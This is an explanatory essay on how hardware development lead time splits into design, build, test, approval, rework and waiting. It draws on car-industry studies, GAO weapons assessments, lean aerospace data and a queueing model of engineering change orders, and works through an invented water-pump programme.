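# Where Time Goes in Hardware Product Development

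## The parts of a hardware schedule

Hardware product development turns an idea for a physical product into a design that a factory can make and customers can buy. The product may be a kettle, a car, a computer chip, a warship or a pacemaker, and complicated products take years to develop. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) studied 29 car programmes at companies in Japan, Europe and the United States and found that they took an average of 54 months from the first concept work to launch. The quickest took 35 months and the slowest 97.

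A *programme* here is the whole effort to develop one product, from a stated start to a stated finish, and its *lead time* is the calendar time between the two. Researchers in operations management, engineering design and project modelling have spent four decades breaking lead times into their parts. This is useful because different parts have to be shortened in different ways. Adding a second engineer may get a set of drawings out sooner, but it won't shorten a durability test that has to run for a thousand hours.

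### Five kinds of time

Developing a small water pump involves most of the same kinds of work as a larger programme. The pump needs an impeller (the wheel that pushes the water), a motor, a circuit board to control the motor, and a plastic housing, which a factory makes by injecting molten plastic into a steel mould.

Design time is spent deciding what the pump will be by calculating, drawing and choosing materials. Build time is spent making physical things, in this case cutting the steel mould, moulding the housings and assembling a few pumps. Test time is spent running those pumps and measuring what happens. Approval time passes while someone with the authority to refuse, such as a safety laboratory or the company's management, decides whether the pump may go ahead. Rework time is spent doing any of this again because the first result was wrong, incomplete or made out of date by another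 change.

Rework consists of more designing, building and testing, so an analyst has to decide whether to count a repeated test as rework or as testing and apply that choice consistently, or the same week gets counted twice.

The table shows an invented schedule for the pump. In the last week of the endurance test, a housing cracks because a designer misread the pressure rating and drew one wall too thin. The mould then has to go back to the toolmaker.

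| Job | Kind of time | Lead time (weeks) | Of which waiting | Effort (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design housing and impeller | Design | 6 | 0 | 480 |
| Make the housing mould | Build | 10 | 6 | 160 |
| Mould housings, assemble pumps | Build | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Endurance test, 1,000 hours | Test | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct the mould, rebuild, retest | Rework | 9 | 0 | 150 |
| Safety certification | Approval | 5 | 4 | 40 |
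| Motor controller, alongside the first two jobs | Design and build | 8 | 0 | 640 |

Everything except the controller happens in sequence, so the programme takes 6 + 10 + 2 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 38 weeks. The controller engineers start on the first day, and the assemblers need the controller board at the end of week 16.

Clark and colleagues describe engineering as a loop in which engineers set goals, draw alternatives, build prototypes, test them and choose, then repeat the process if the results are not good enough. One pass is a *design-build-test cycle*. The pump's housing goes through two cycles, the second of which is unplanned.

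### Effort, touch time and the critical path

*Effort* is the hours of labour that people charge to a programme. It adds up across people, whereas lead time depends on which jobs have to follow others. The controller takes 640 of the pump's 1,580 hours, more than any other job. The endurance test takes 30 hours of a technician's labour but lasts six weeks.

Engineering hours are a poor guide to lead time in cars too. Clark and colleagues recorded between 426,000 and 7 million engineering hours per programme, a sixteenfold range, while lead times varied less than threefold. Some of the spread in hours depends on whose work is counted, because the figures leave out engineering that suppliers did. The researchers estimated that suppliers did about half the engineering on the Japanese cars and 15 per cent on the American ones. Once they corrected for this and for parts borrowed from other models,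 the ratio of American to Japanese hours fell from 3:1 to 1.8:1.

A job's lead time can also be divided into *touch time*, when someone or something is working on the job, and *waiting time*, when nothing is. The pump's mould takes ten weeks, but the toolmaker works on it for only four. For the other six, the order sits in the toolroom's queue. The endurance test is all touch time because the rig keeps running even when nobody is in the building. Over the whole 38 weeks, the pump spends ten waiting.

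Real jobs seem to wait more than that. McManus (2005), in the *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual*, a guide for American aerospace companies, reports that engineering jobs sat idle 62 per cent of the time while the engineers worked on other jobs. McManus also warns that the vocabulary is not standardised. He uses "cycle time" for the calendar time a task takes, and notes that a leading textbook contradicts itself about the term. Anyone comparing published figures has to check when each author started measuring.

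The *critical path* is the chain of dependent jobs that sets the finish date. *Ten Best Practices*, the scheduling guide of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as the longest path through the sequence of activities, and defines *slack* (or total float) as how far an activity can slip before the estimated finish date moves. The pump's controller has eight weeks of slack because its engineers finish at the end of week 8 and nobody needs the board until the end of week 16.

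Suppose the company doubles the speed of the controller team. The board is ready in four weeks instead of eight, which saves 320 hours, a fifth of the programme's total effort. The pump still launches on the same day, because the finished board sits on a shelf for twelve weeks instead of eight. Halving the housing design time saves only 240 hours but brings the launch forward by three weeks.

The path can also move. If the toolmaker could deliver the mould in one week instead of ten, the company could mould housings from the end of week 7, but the assemblers would have to wait for the controller until the end of week 8. Delivering the mould nine weeks sooner would therefore shorten the programme by eight weeks.

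McManus's worked example, the preliminary design of an aircraft, includes a case of this. Two tasks added no value: a round of data gathering by the group that estimates weights, and a drawing review that had become a formality. He recommends dropping both, but notes that neither was on the critical path, so dropping them would not shorten the process. A computer model of the structure held up the process because it was slow to build and had a queue in front of it.

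### Planned iteration and rework

Engineers sometimes repeat work on purpose. During the six weeks of design, the pump engineers might print three impellers with different blade angles, run each in a tank and keep the best. This is *planned iteration*, repetition that engineers schedule because they need the knowledge it produces. Without it, they would be guessing at blade angles. The second round on the mould is rework, which only produces a housing that should have existed already. Avoiding rework would deliver an equally good pump nine weeks earlier.

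Costa and Sobek (2003), in *Iteration in Engineering Design*, complain that "iteration" has become an umbrella word for both rework and progress, and they propose a test to distinguish them. If a designer repeats the same activity on the same part of the problem at the same level of detail, the repetition is probably rework. If the part of the problem or the level of detail has changed, the design is moving forward. In their example, a customer finds that the blades of a finished pocket knife design jam when more than one tool is open. This breaks the requirements, so the fix is rework. If the customer instead finds the knife confusing and asks for fewer tools and a safer folding mechanism, Costa and Sobek do not count the change as rework, because the problem changed and the designer had made no mistake.

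In both versions the designer goes back over finished work, and both count as rework under the broader definition, which includes work overtaken by a change. The test also fails for the three impellers, because the engineers deliberately repeat the same activity on the same part at the same level of detail. The impellers differ from the cracked housing in what the engineers intended, which is seldom recorded.

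A drawing register lists revisions A, B and C but not the reasons for them. Cooper (1993), in *The rework cycle*, treats such revisions as a visible sign of rework and reports that experienced companies expect two, three or four per drawing, though he also calls design naturally iterative. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, do not separate rework from iteration. In their simulation of a chip programme, "iteration" means any work on a task after its first completion, whether it corrects a defect or improves quality.

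Asking people works little better. In McManus's aircraft example, the engineers had to estimate how often their tasks needed rework. Some took the question as a criticism, others included their normal iterations, and McManus doubted the answers were of much value. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) probably has the same problem. It surveyed teams in the European Rover Challenge, a contest for student-built planetary rovers, and many teams estimated that they spent 20 to 40 per cent of their time revisiting previous work. The paper treats this as rework, but revisiting previous work could mean building a planned second prototype as well as fixing a broken bracket. Such estimates can be too low if engineers feel accused, or too high if they count every repeated step as rework.

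### What each research tradition counts

Most published numbers on development time come from four research traditions, and the findings of each depend a good deal on what it counts. Comparative studies of car projects count the hours and months that whole programmes take, in order to explain why some companies need fewer than others. A comparison can only explain what varies, so these studies would miss a crash test that took every company the same number of weeks, and they tend to find causes in management. A follow-up from the 1990s, *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, attributes the progress of American and European companies towards Japanese performance to changes in how they used suppliers, overlapped phases and managed projects.

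Task-dependency models show the links between tasks. The best known is probably the design structure matrix, according to *Process models in design and development* (Wynn and Clarkson, 2017). It is a square grid with a row and a column for every task, and a mark wherever the row's task needs information from the column's. If a planner can order the tasks so that every mark falls below the diagonal, each task gets its information from earlier ones. A mark above the diagonal means an early task needs something from a later one, so somebody has to guess and perhaps redo the work. Researchers who draw these grids tend to find loops and recommend a better order of work. The classic critical-path network has no loops, so it leaves out iteration.

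Simulation models of rework track pieces of work as they flow through a programme, including the pieces that have to be redone. Cooper criticises ordinary plans because they treat every task as "to be done", "in process" or "done", with no allowance for work done badly. After analysing more than sixty large programmes, he reports that rework can make up most of the work. Those programmes were probably not a representative sample, since Ford and Sterman mention that consultants, including Cooper's firm, have used such models extensively in litigation over cost overruns.

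Lean studies look for waste in engineering, as Toyota did in its factories. They follow a job instead of an engineer and count the hours it spends waiting. McManus cites idle times of 75 to 90 per cent from companies' improvement exercises, but the companies had picked bottlenecks to improve, so these figures may be higher than is typical. Clark and colleagues' sample may have the opposite bias, because car makers tended to offer programmes that they considered successful.

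These results can't be added together, because McManus's 62 per cent is a share of a job's lead time and Cooper's "majority" is a share of the work. Neither figure shows how much of the lost time lay on the critical path, which determines how long the programme takes. If the pump's housing designers had needed no time at all, the programme would still have taken 32 weeks, because the rig would still have had to run its thousand hours and the toolroom's queue would have been just as long. Ford and Sterman illustrate the general point with the steel frame of a ten-storey building. With a given technology, installing, inspecting and correcting a beam each take some average time, however many labourers and cranes the builder hires. A model that leaves this out predicts that infinite labour would finish the building almost instantly.

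But good thinking can also save time in the parts of the schedule that involve no thinking. If an engineer had noticed the thin wall before the toolmaker cut any steel, the project would have saved nine weeks, one and a half times as long as the whole housing design took. Some of the waiting is also just for a person to read a file, rather than for a machine. Which parts of the schedule would shrink if engineers, or AI systems working with them, thought much faster?

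## Dividing programmes into phases and comparing industries

To estimate how much time faster thinking could save, an analyst needs to know how long the phases of real programmes last. Published phase lengths are scarce. Totals for whole programmes are easier to find, but they depend on which events the analyst counts as the start and end.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In *Development period and Its Reduction*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, Fujimoto describes different ways to measure lead time. It can start when planning starts, when managers approve the plan or when designers begin designing, and end when production starts or when the product goes on sale. One programme can therefore have six different lead times, all correct.

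The water pump's 38 weeks began when its designers started work, just after managers approved the concept. Suppose a salesman had suggested the pump 22 weeks earlier, and the company had spent those weeks interviewing customers, estimating costs and waiting for the next investment meeting. The programme would be 60 weeks long if counted from the salesman's suggestion.

| Phase of the pump programme | Weeks | Share, counting from concept approval | Share, counting from first idea |
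|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept approval | 22 | Not counted | 37% |
| Design | 6 | 16% | 10% |
| Build | 12 | 32% | 20% |
| Test | 6 | 16% | 10% |
| Rework | 9 | 24% | 15% |
| Safety certification | 5 | 13% | 8% |

Every phase from design onwards loses more than a third of its share, although the work is the same. Halving the design time would save three weeks in both cases, which is 8 per cent of the shorter programme and 5 per cent of the longer one.

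An event that leaves a record, such as the first hours charged to the programme's account, is a better starting point than the first idea, because people seldom write down the date of an idea. Clark and colleagues measured from when a company began organised work on the product concept to when the car reached the market. A Japanese survey of 160 products, which Fujimoto cites, starts earlier, with the early development of each product's main technology.

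Some of the work may fall outside the programme. Car makers often develop engines separately, and Clark and colleagues counted the engineering hours spent fitting the engine and transmission to the new car, but not those spent developing them.

Published lead times for cars are easy to confuse because some cover the whole programme and others only engineering. The Japanese programmes that Clark and colleagues studied averaged 42.6 months from the first concept work to launch. *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving* (Fujimoto, 1997) reports that some Japanese makers cut their engineering lead time from about 30 months to about 20 in the mid-1990s. Subtracting 30 from 42.6 leaves about a year for concept work and planning, but this estimate is rough because 42.6 is an average for twelve cars and 30 is a round number.

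If planning still took a year afterwards, cutting engineering time by a third shortened the whole programme by less than a quarter and raised planning's share of it from 30 to 39 per cent. *Reduction of Development Lead Time Through Improvements in the Development Process* gives what looks like the same 20-month figure simply as the lead time for product development. Comparing that figure with 42.6 months would wrongly suggest that Japanese companies had halved the whole programme.

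Clark and colleagues also timed the launch, from first production to first sale, at twelve of the car makers. It took one month at the Japanese companies, two at the European ones and four at the American ones. The Japanese lead over American programmes therefore grows from about 16 months at the start of production to about 19 at the first sale.

Factories had not yet returned to normal quality at that point. Japanese projects took 1.4 months to do so, and American ones took 11. If those months also run from the start of production, measuring development time until quality returns to normal puts the Japanese projects about 26 months ahead.

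### Where one phase ends and the next begins

Clark and colleagues divide development into four activities by what each one produces. Concept generation produces a written statement of the product concept. Product planning turns the concept into detailed targets for performance, cost and styling. Product engineering turns the targets into detailed drawings, backed by prototypes. Production engineering turns the drawings into tools, equipment and a working factory process. It also includes the pilot runs.

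Not all of these outputs have a clear date. Engineers release drawings in batches and go on revising them, so the "end of product engineering" could mean the first release, the last release before launch or the last revision. Clark (1989), in *Project Scope and Project Performance*, analysed the same 29 cars with a single boundary, the point at which top management approved the programme. Everything before approval counts as planning, and the rest of the design work, the tooling and the launch form one long stage.

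After allowing for differences in price, size and number of body types, Clark found that the Japanese programmes were 16.5 months faster than the others. Even a coarse division into phases shows that 7.7 months of that lead came before approval and 8.8 after it. A study that measured only the time after approval would have missed nearly half of the lead.

Phases can also overlap, and then their shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Clark and colleagues divided the time spent in engineering stages by the total engineering lead time. They got 1.63 for Japanese programmes, 1.53 for American ones and 1.37 for European ones. An analyst can report the overlapping shares as they stand, or assign each week only to the phase on the critical path that week. The second method is more useful for estimating savings, because it doesn't count the same week twice.

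### Car programmes by region

The car study is still unusually good evidence because the researchers defined the start and finish, checked questionnaires against company documents and interviewed the people involved. They included only entirely new models and major changes in which more than half the parts were new. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987.

| | Japan | United States | Europe |
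|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time (months) | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Shortest and longest (months) | 35–51 | 50–77 | 46–97 |
| Average engineering hours (millions) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Hours corrected for suppliers' work and reused parts (millions) | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Average price (1987 dollars) | 9,238 | 13,193 | 19,720 |

The slowest Japanese programme took about as long as the fastest American one. But the Japanese cars were also cheaper and mostly smaller, so part of the gap comes from comparing different products. Fujimoto gives totals corrected for this: 46 months in Japan, 60 in the United States, 56 for European volume manufacturers and 63 for European luxury manufacturers. The correction reduces the Japanese lead over the Americans from 19 months to 14. The European average had combined two different groups, and the corrected total for the volume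 manufacturers is shorter than the American one.

The hours are harder to interpret than the lead times because they leave out production engineering, which most of the companies did not track. The lead times include it, so dividing the hours by the lead times would give a meaningless figure for staffing.

The correction for suppliers, which brought the ratio of American to Japanese hours down to 1.8:1, is also uncertain. The 1987 calculation implies that 57 per cent of the engineering in the Japanese cars came from suppliers or earlier projects. Two years later, Clark made a similar correction for the same cars and put the outside share at 44 per cent, which leaves the ratio at 2.4:1.

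Later studies extended the series. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* describes a combined set of 72 car projects between 1980 and 1999, timed from the start of a new vehicle concept to the first retail sale. Western companies narrowed the gap with Japan in the early 1990s, but it had widened again by the end of the decade. An average from the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to how long a car takes to develop now.

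### Weapons and other products

American defence programmes normally take far longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive programmes, of which 75 are "major defense acquisition programs", the formal category for the largest ones. These now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, which may come well before the armed forces have all the ships or missiles they ordered.

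Surveys of ordinary companies cover more industries in less detail. The Product Development and Management Association (PDMA) has surveyed companies' development practices since 1990. Its 2012 survey, reported in *The Best vs. the Rest*, collected data from 453 business units in 24 countries. Projects took less time than in the 2004 survey, mostly because the development stage was shorter. The *front end* is the work of finding, choosing and defining a product before full development. It took about as long as before, so its share of the total rose, just as planning's share would have risen in the Japanese car projects.

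Few studies break down development time by phase for other industries. Griffin, Langerak and Eling (2013), in *A Stage-Wise Approach to Exploring Performance Effects of Cycle Time Reduction*, found that the vast majority of earlier research on development time and product success had treated the process as a whole. They propose splitting it into the front end, development and commercialisation. Companies use different methods to shorten different stages, so the total time can't show which method worked.

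The next table puts the available averages together. A dash marks a figure that these sources' averages do not supply.

| Programmes | Clock runs from and to | Average total | Share before engineering | Share from engineering to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cars, 1980s (Clark and colleagues; Fujimoto) | First concept work to launch | 43 months | About 30% | About 70% |
| American cars, 1980s (Clark and colleagues) | First concept work to launch | 62 months | — | — |
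| European cars, 1980s (Clark and colleagues) | First concept work to launch | 63 months | — | — |
| Major US weapons, 2026 (GAO) | Programme start to first capability | Over 12 years, partly planned | — | — |
| Products of 453 business units, 2012 (PDMA) | — | — | Not comparable: trend only | Not comparable: trend only |
| Products of 105 business units (University at Buffalo's *Stage 1*) | — | — | Not comparable: 12% of cost | — |

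Only one row of the table gives shares of time, and those come from subtracting a rounded figure from an average. The table has no rows for chips, spacecraft or medical devices. It supports the claim that a major American weapon takes more than twice as long to develop as an American car did in the 1980s, but it doesn't show whether the extra years go to design, building, testing or approval.

The 12 per cent in the last row is the proportion of a project's cost that companies spent on preparatory work before development began, not a phase's share of the project's time. Cost and time shares can differ widely. For example, the pump's endurance test uses 2 per cent of the programme's labour but 16 per cent of its calendar time.

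One company's figures cannot represent its whole industry. According to the National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992), careful studies of copiers, workstations and cars found that some companies took up to twice as long as others to do similar projects. A comparison between one copier maker and one car maker could therefore easily reflect differences between the companies more than differences between the products.

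### What makes a programme longer

The best-measured predictor in the car data is what Clark calls *scope*, the fraction of a car's engineering that the project team does itself. He estimates it as

NH = 1 − b[C + S(1 − C)]

where NH stands for "new in-house", C is the fraction of parts that come off the shelf, S is the suppliers' share of the engineering on the new parts, and b is the share of all engineering that concerns particular parts instead of the whole car. Companies did not keep records of b, so Clark set it at 0.7 after talking to engineering managers. If a fifth of the parts are off the shelf and suppliers engineer half of the rest, scope is 1 − 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.58. The Japanese average was 0.57 and the American 0.66.

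A 0.1 increase in scope was associated with four to five more months of lead time, all of it before approval. Adjusting for scope reduced the Japanese advantage in planning from 7.7 months to 3.5 months, a difference within the margin of error. The Japanese advantage after approval did not shrink.

Clark's explanation is that new in-house parts raise harder questions during planning and involve more departments. In several cases, managers told the researchers that their own parts divisions were more bureaucratic to work with than outside suppliers. If Clark is right, much of this time is spent getting people to agree, and faster engineering calculations would shorten only some of it.

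The evidence that more complicated cars take longer to develop is surprisingly weak. The 1987 analysis used price as a rough measure of complexity and found that cars priced $9,500 higher took about five and a half months longer. When Clark reanalysed the cars in 1989 with similar controls, the estimate fell to about two and a half months, and he could no longer reliably distinguish it from zero. He suggests that some critical-path tasks, such as making the dies that press body panels, may take about the same time for any car. Companies may also do the extra work in parallel.

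Complexity may still be important across industries. All 29 products were cars, so the sample can reveal little about differences between products as dissimilar as a kettle and a submarine.

Novelty has a clearer effect when a programme depends on technology that doesn't work yet. The Defense Department has a faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment, the "middle tier of acquisition", which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies made only limited progress on them. GAO recommends that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. This would presumably make the programmes shorter, partly because some of the work would be done before they officially started.

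Team structure appears to matter, though the car data can't isolate its effect. Clark and colleagues distinguish three structures. In a *functional* structure there is no project manager, and departments coordinate through their hierarchy, rules and procedures. A *lightweight* project manager coordinates the work but has little influence over its content. A *heavyweight* project manager is responsible for every aspect of the project, works directly with the engineers and ranks about as high as the head of a major department.

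With price, body types and scope held constant, programmes with heavyweight managers finished 17.5 months sooner than functional ones, and those with lightweight managers 8.5 months sooner. But only four programmes had heavyweight managers, and most were Japanese. When the researchers also controlled for whether a programme was Japanese, the estimates fell to 10.5 and 5.1 months, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. A heavyweight manager may save a year, or Japanese companies may have been faster for other reasons and also happened to appoint such managers.

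Slower programmes also had more engineers. Among the 22 programmes with staffing data, heavyweight teams averaged 333 engineers and functional teams 1,421. Lead time rose with the number of participants (a correlation of about 0.6), but this doesn't prove that large teams slow programmes down, since a longer programme has more time for people to join and leave.

In the set of 72 projects that MIT Sloan Management Review describes, the faster programmes used fewer engineering hours. Clark and colleagues suggest one reason is that when one part is delayed, everyone else on a dedicated team keeps working on the car, which adds hours. In a functional organisation, people whose work the delay doesn't affect move to another project. This explanation fits the data, in which Japanese programmes that were slower than expected also used more hours than expected, while American and European programmes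 showed almost no such link.

Better tools did not reliably produce faster programmes either. When the gap between Japanese and Western car makers widened again in the late 1990s, the Western companies were using more advanced three-dimensional design software and more detailed crash simulations. They had also adopted much of the Japanese approach to suppliers, project management and parallel work, which had seemed to explain the gap a decade earlier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the causes were the way companies fitted the tools into their existing organisations, along with complacency and poor planning at some of them. This suggests that a new engineering tool may not shorten schedules by itself, though the tools of the 1990s automated far less of an engineer's reasoning than current AI systems can.

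According to Quality Magazine's *Mitsubishi Strives for Quality*, Mitsubishi Motors extended its development time from 30 months to 40 to improve quality, because too many changes were arriving in the last stages. In the 1990s follow-up to the car study, *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, Korean makers were relatively efficient in lead time but had lower design quality. Speed comparisons that ignore quality will make a company that launches too early look better than it is.

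These findings do not provide a checklist of good practice. Knudsen reports that no single capability was necessary or sufficient to explain the best performance in PDMA's 2021 survey of 651 companies in 37 countries. The survey covered innovation success as a whole, and speed is only one part of that.

### Errors in the dates

Many published durations are based on plans. An earlier GAO assessment, quoted in Liberty Nation News' *Pentagon Ponderously Slow to Field Weapons*, found that major programmes that had not yet delivered anything planned to take more than 10 years on average. The current 12-year average also relies on planned dates. GAO found that some programmes were postponing intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates, and it expects the average to rise when those delivery dates slip.

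Industrial programmes also run late. In the car study, half of the American programmes missed their introduction dates, as did a third of the European and a sixth of the Japanese ones. Comparing planned rather than actual dates would therefore have favoured the Americans most. In WardsAuto's *Shrinking Product Development Time*, a General Motors executive said that most of the company's new programmes were on 24-month schedules. That is a planned figure, so it isn't comparable with the 61.9 months that American programmes actually took.

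Duration and delay are also easy to confuse. A programme that takes 12 years as planned is not late. The Army Times headline *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) presents the average length of a programme as a delay, although the article itself quotes GAO correctly.

Using only completed programmes avoids the problem with plans but can make the average duration too short. Suppose a company starts ten programmes in the same year, and five will take four years and five will take ten. An analyst who averages the finished ones after six years will get four years, although the true average is seven. Statisticians deal with this by keeping the unfinished programmes in the sample and recording each one as taking at least six years.

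Cancelled programmes are harder to handle because they have no finish date. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the costliest American weapon programmes since 1990 have often failed to deliver a usable capability. The average development time of delivered weapons excludes the time spent on those failures.

Car makers rarely cancel a programme once engineering has begun, so Clark and colleagues probably missed little engineering work by studying only finished cars. They may have missed more planning work, since cancellations tend to come early in planning. In the 2012 PDMA survey, the best companies started 4.5 ideas for every successful product, and the rest started 11.4. A company that counts the time spent on discarded ideas will therefore measure a much longer front end than one that only traces each successful product back to its beginning.

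Surveys also depend on what managers remember and which products they choose. Beers (1996), in *Research Evaluation*, reviews a study of ways to speed up development, based on 44 usable replies to questionnaires sent to 120 general managers of electronics manufacturers. Each manager rated a recent product of their own choice, often on five-point scales. A manager who remembers a project as well run may also remember it as quick, so the survey could show a link between good management and speed even if none exists. Documents with dates, such as purchase orders and test reports, are a better source, and they exist for failed products as well as successful ones.

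Even accurate dates can mislead if the phases are too broad. An ordinary phase chart would not show most of the pump's rework. If the company defines testing as everything between the first test and the last, testing takes 15 weeks, from the end of week 18 to the end of week 33, or 39 per cent of the programme. The endurance test itself took six of those weeks, and the other nine were spent fixing the thin wall and testing again.

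The company would gain more from a better check of the drawings than from a faster test rig, but an engineer reading the chart might conclude that it needs the rig. The chart also shows the mould's six weeks in the toolroom's queue as build time, so a reader can't tell that the mould was waiting.

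## Measuring how long engineering work waits

Timesheets would not show the pump mould's wait in the toolroom's queue either, because people charge hours only to jobs they are working on. To find waiting time, an analyst has to track the job rather than people's hours.

### Following a job instead of a person

The analyst picks items that can be identified at every desk they reach, such as numbered drawings or *engineering change orders*, which are formal requests to alter a part, drawing or program that the company has already released. The analyst records when each item reached each desk, when somebody started and stopped working on it, and when they passed it on. The hours between a start and a stop are touch time. For the remaining hours, the analyst asks the people involved what the item was waiting for. Lean practitioners draw the result as a *value-stream map*, a chart of the item's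 route through the organisation with the times marked at each step.

Tracking jobs shows waiting time that tracking people does not. An engineer with five open jobs who works on one at a time can be busy all week, yet each job sits idle for 80 per cent of that time on average.

Kato (2005), in *Development of a Process for Continuous Creation of Lean Value*, measured how long engineers waited for work and how long their tasks sat idle. The study covered three projects at two companies in Japan, where teams of five or six engineers were writing software to run inside new hardware. Kato interviewed the engineers and mapped their tasks. On the project with the most idle work, the engineers waited for only four hours in every fifty weeks, but their tasks accumulated 64 working days of idle time in an average week. About 13 tasks were therefore idle at any moment, or two per engineer. Once an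 engineer put a task down, an average of 12 working days passed before anyone picked it up again.

Waiting can also create work, because a half-finished task may go out of date. Kato estimated that on this project a month's wait added an average of about 6 per cent to the work. However, 95 per cent of the idle periods added no work.

The result also depends on whether a study counts nights and weekends, which add to the measured waiting time. A job that somebody works on for all 40 hours of a working week is still untouched for 76 per cent of the week's 168 hours.

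### The aerospace figures

The 62 per cent idle time that McManus reports comes from the Lean Aerospace Initiative, a consortium of MIT, American aerospace companies and government agencies. McManus combines it with a survey in which engineers judged that 31 per cent of the hours they charged added value, 29 per cent went on necessary support such as setting up, and 40 per cent were pure waste. If a job is active 38 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of that activity adds value, engineers are adding value to it only 12 per cent of the time.

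The multiplication is shaky because the two numbers come from different samples. Murman (2008) reports in *Lean Aerospace Engineering* that the 62 per cent comes from a detailed study at a member company and the 31 per cent from an opinion survey at a workshop. Multiplying them is right only if the people at the workshop would have judged the member company's active hours the same way. McManus calls the result notional and concedes in an endnote that combining the studies is "not strictly valid".

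The 31 per cent is also the less reliable number, because the engineers rated their own work and had to decide what counted as value. McManus quotes the engineering researcher Tyson Browning, who says that every valuable activity contains parts that add no value. If an analyst keeps dividing activities into smaller pieces, eventually only the finished output adds value. The idle share doesn't have this problem, because whether anyone worked on a drawing on a given day is a matter of fact. Even if every active hour had added value, the jobs would have been gaining value only 38 per cent of the time.

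But one company's idle share may not be typical, and the higher shares from improvement exercises describe only bottlenecks. McManus describes a training game that imitates an engineering office, in which easy and hard jobs pass between departments that don't coordinate. Jobs in the game regularly spend more than half their time idle because of queues alone. This makes the 62 per cent plausible, although the game's result depends on rules its designers chose.

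An aerospace company's changes to its drawing release process are better evidence that companies can remove much of the waiting. The company moved each drawing on by itself instead of in a batch and cut the number of required signatures by 63 per cent, but kept every significant engineering and checking step. Release times fell sharply on average and varied much less between drawings. The share of released drawings with defects that needed rework fell from 66 per cent to under 3 per cent. The company saved few engineering hours, so most of the reduction in release time must have been waiting.

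McManus took this case from a presentation at a workshop for the consortium's members, where companies are more likely to present successes than failures. The company also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

A fast trial run would be even weaker evidence. McManus notes that companies can rush one urgent job through almost any process by giving it priority at every step, but that two rushed jobs will pile up in front of the slowest task.

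### Five hours of work in 56 hours

Jobs can wait a long time even when everyone has enough hours to do the work. *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1999) shows how this happens, using changes to a new car's climate-control system, which has to fit around many other parts.

A typical change starts with a fault in a prototype. *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999), a companion study of the same car maker, describes rubber water pipes that leak because the engine compartment gets too hot. Engineers log the problem, discuss it with the teams responsible for neighbouring parts, reproduce the leak and compare solutions. Then the project manager and the accountants have to agree before the purchasing department can order new pipes. Each step took between half an hour and a few days, but changes took weeks or months,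 and some problems stayed open for more than a year. Terwiesch and Loch also cite a study of aircraft-body manufacturing in which work made up only 8.5 per cent of the time changes took.

To explain the delay, Loch and Terwiesch built a simplified model of the approval process. Twenty changes arrive in an average week, at random times. Two climate-control engineers work out solutions, and a simulation engineer tests them on a computer. A cost analyst then checks the effect on cost, the project manager approves the change, and a purchaser orders the parts. The project manager needs ten minutes per change but decides only at a weekly meeting.

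The simulation engineer spends 30 minutes preparing files for each new type of problem, and so handles similar changes in pairs, preparing the files once for both. The next table gives the model's results in working hours, at 40 hours a week. *Utilisation* is the share of a person's available time that incoming work takes up.

| Station | Work per change | Utilisation | Average time at station, by formula | Average time at station, by computer simulation |
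|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-control engineers (two) | 2 hours | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Simulation engineer | 1.6 hours, plus file preparation | 92.5% | 25 | 25 |
| Cost analyst | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Project manager | 10 minutes | 8% | 20 | 20 |
| Purchaser | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 1 | 8 |

A change takes 56 hours on average, almost one and a half working weeks, although people spend only about five hours working on it. The 56 hours leave out the cost analyst's hour, because the analyst works while the change is waiting for the meeting. One change in ten takes more than 96 hours.

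The meeting delays changes twice. A change first waits an average of half a week (20 hours) for the meeting. The project manager then releases about 20 changes at once, and the purchaser needs two days to work through them. A change therefore spends an average of eight hours with the purchaser, instead of the one hour given by the formula, which is for changes that arrive one at a time. Together, these delays make the meeting responsible for about 27 of the 56 hours, even though nobody who approves or orders these changes is short of time for them.

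The 56 hours come from a model, not a measurement. Loch and Terwiesch simplified the model to explain the process, and it leaves out changes that the project manager rejects and sends back. Real changes took longer, and Terwiesch and Loch attribute part of the delay to causes outside the model, such as one change forcing others.

### The waiting formula

The simulation engineer can only just keep up with the work. At 92.5 per cent utilisation, a 40-hour week leaves three spare hours. If one difficult change takes six hours longer than usual, the engineer needs two weeks' spare time to catch up, and more changes arrive in the meantime.

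Loch and Terwiesch calculate the utilisation as

u = R(p + s/b)

where R is the number of changes arriving per hour, p is the processing time per change, s is the set-up time and b is the number of changes in a batch. With 0.5 changes an hour, 1.6 hours of processing, half an hour of set-up and batches of two, u is 0.5 × (1.6 + 0.25) = 0.925. Without batches it would be 1.05, so the engineer would fall further behind every week.

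The average wait before work starts is then approximately

Wait = ½(CVa² + CVp²) × u/(1−u) × (s + bp)

CVa measures how irregularly work arrives. It is the *coefficient of variation* (standard deviation divided by average) of the gaps between arrivals. CVp is the same measure for processing times. On a perfectly regular assembly line, both would be zero and nothing would wait. Loch and Terwiesch set both to 1 for single changes, which they consider a reasonable estimate for work this unpredictable. The last term, s + bp, is the time to process one batch.

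The middle term, u/(1−u), is why busy people have such long queues. It is 1 at 50 per cent utilisation, 4 at 80 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent, so going from 90 to 95 per cent more than doubles the wait while adding only a little work.

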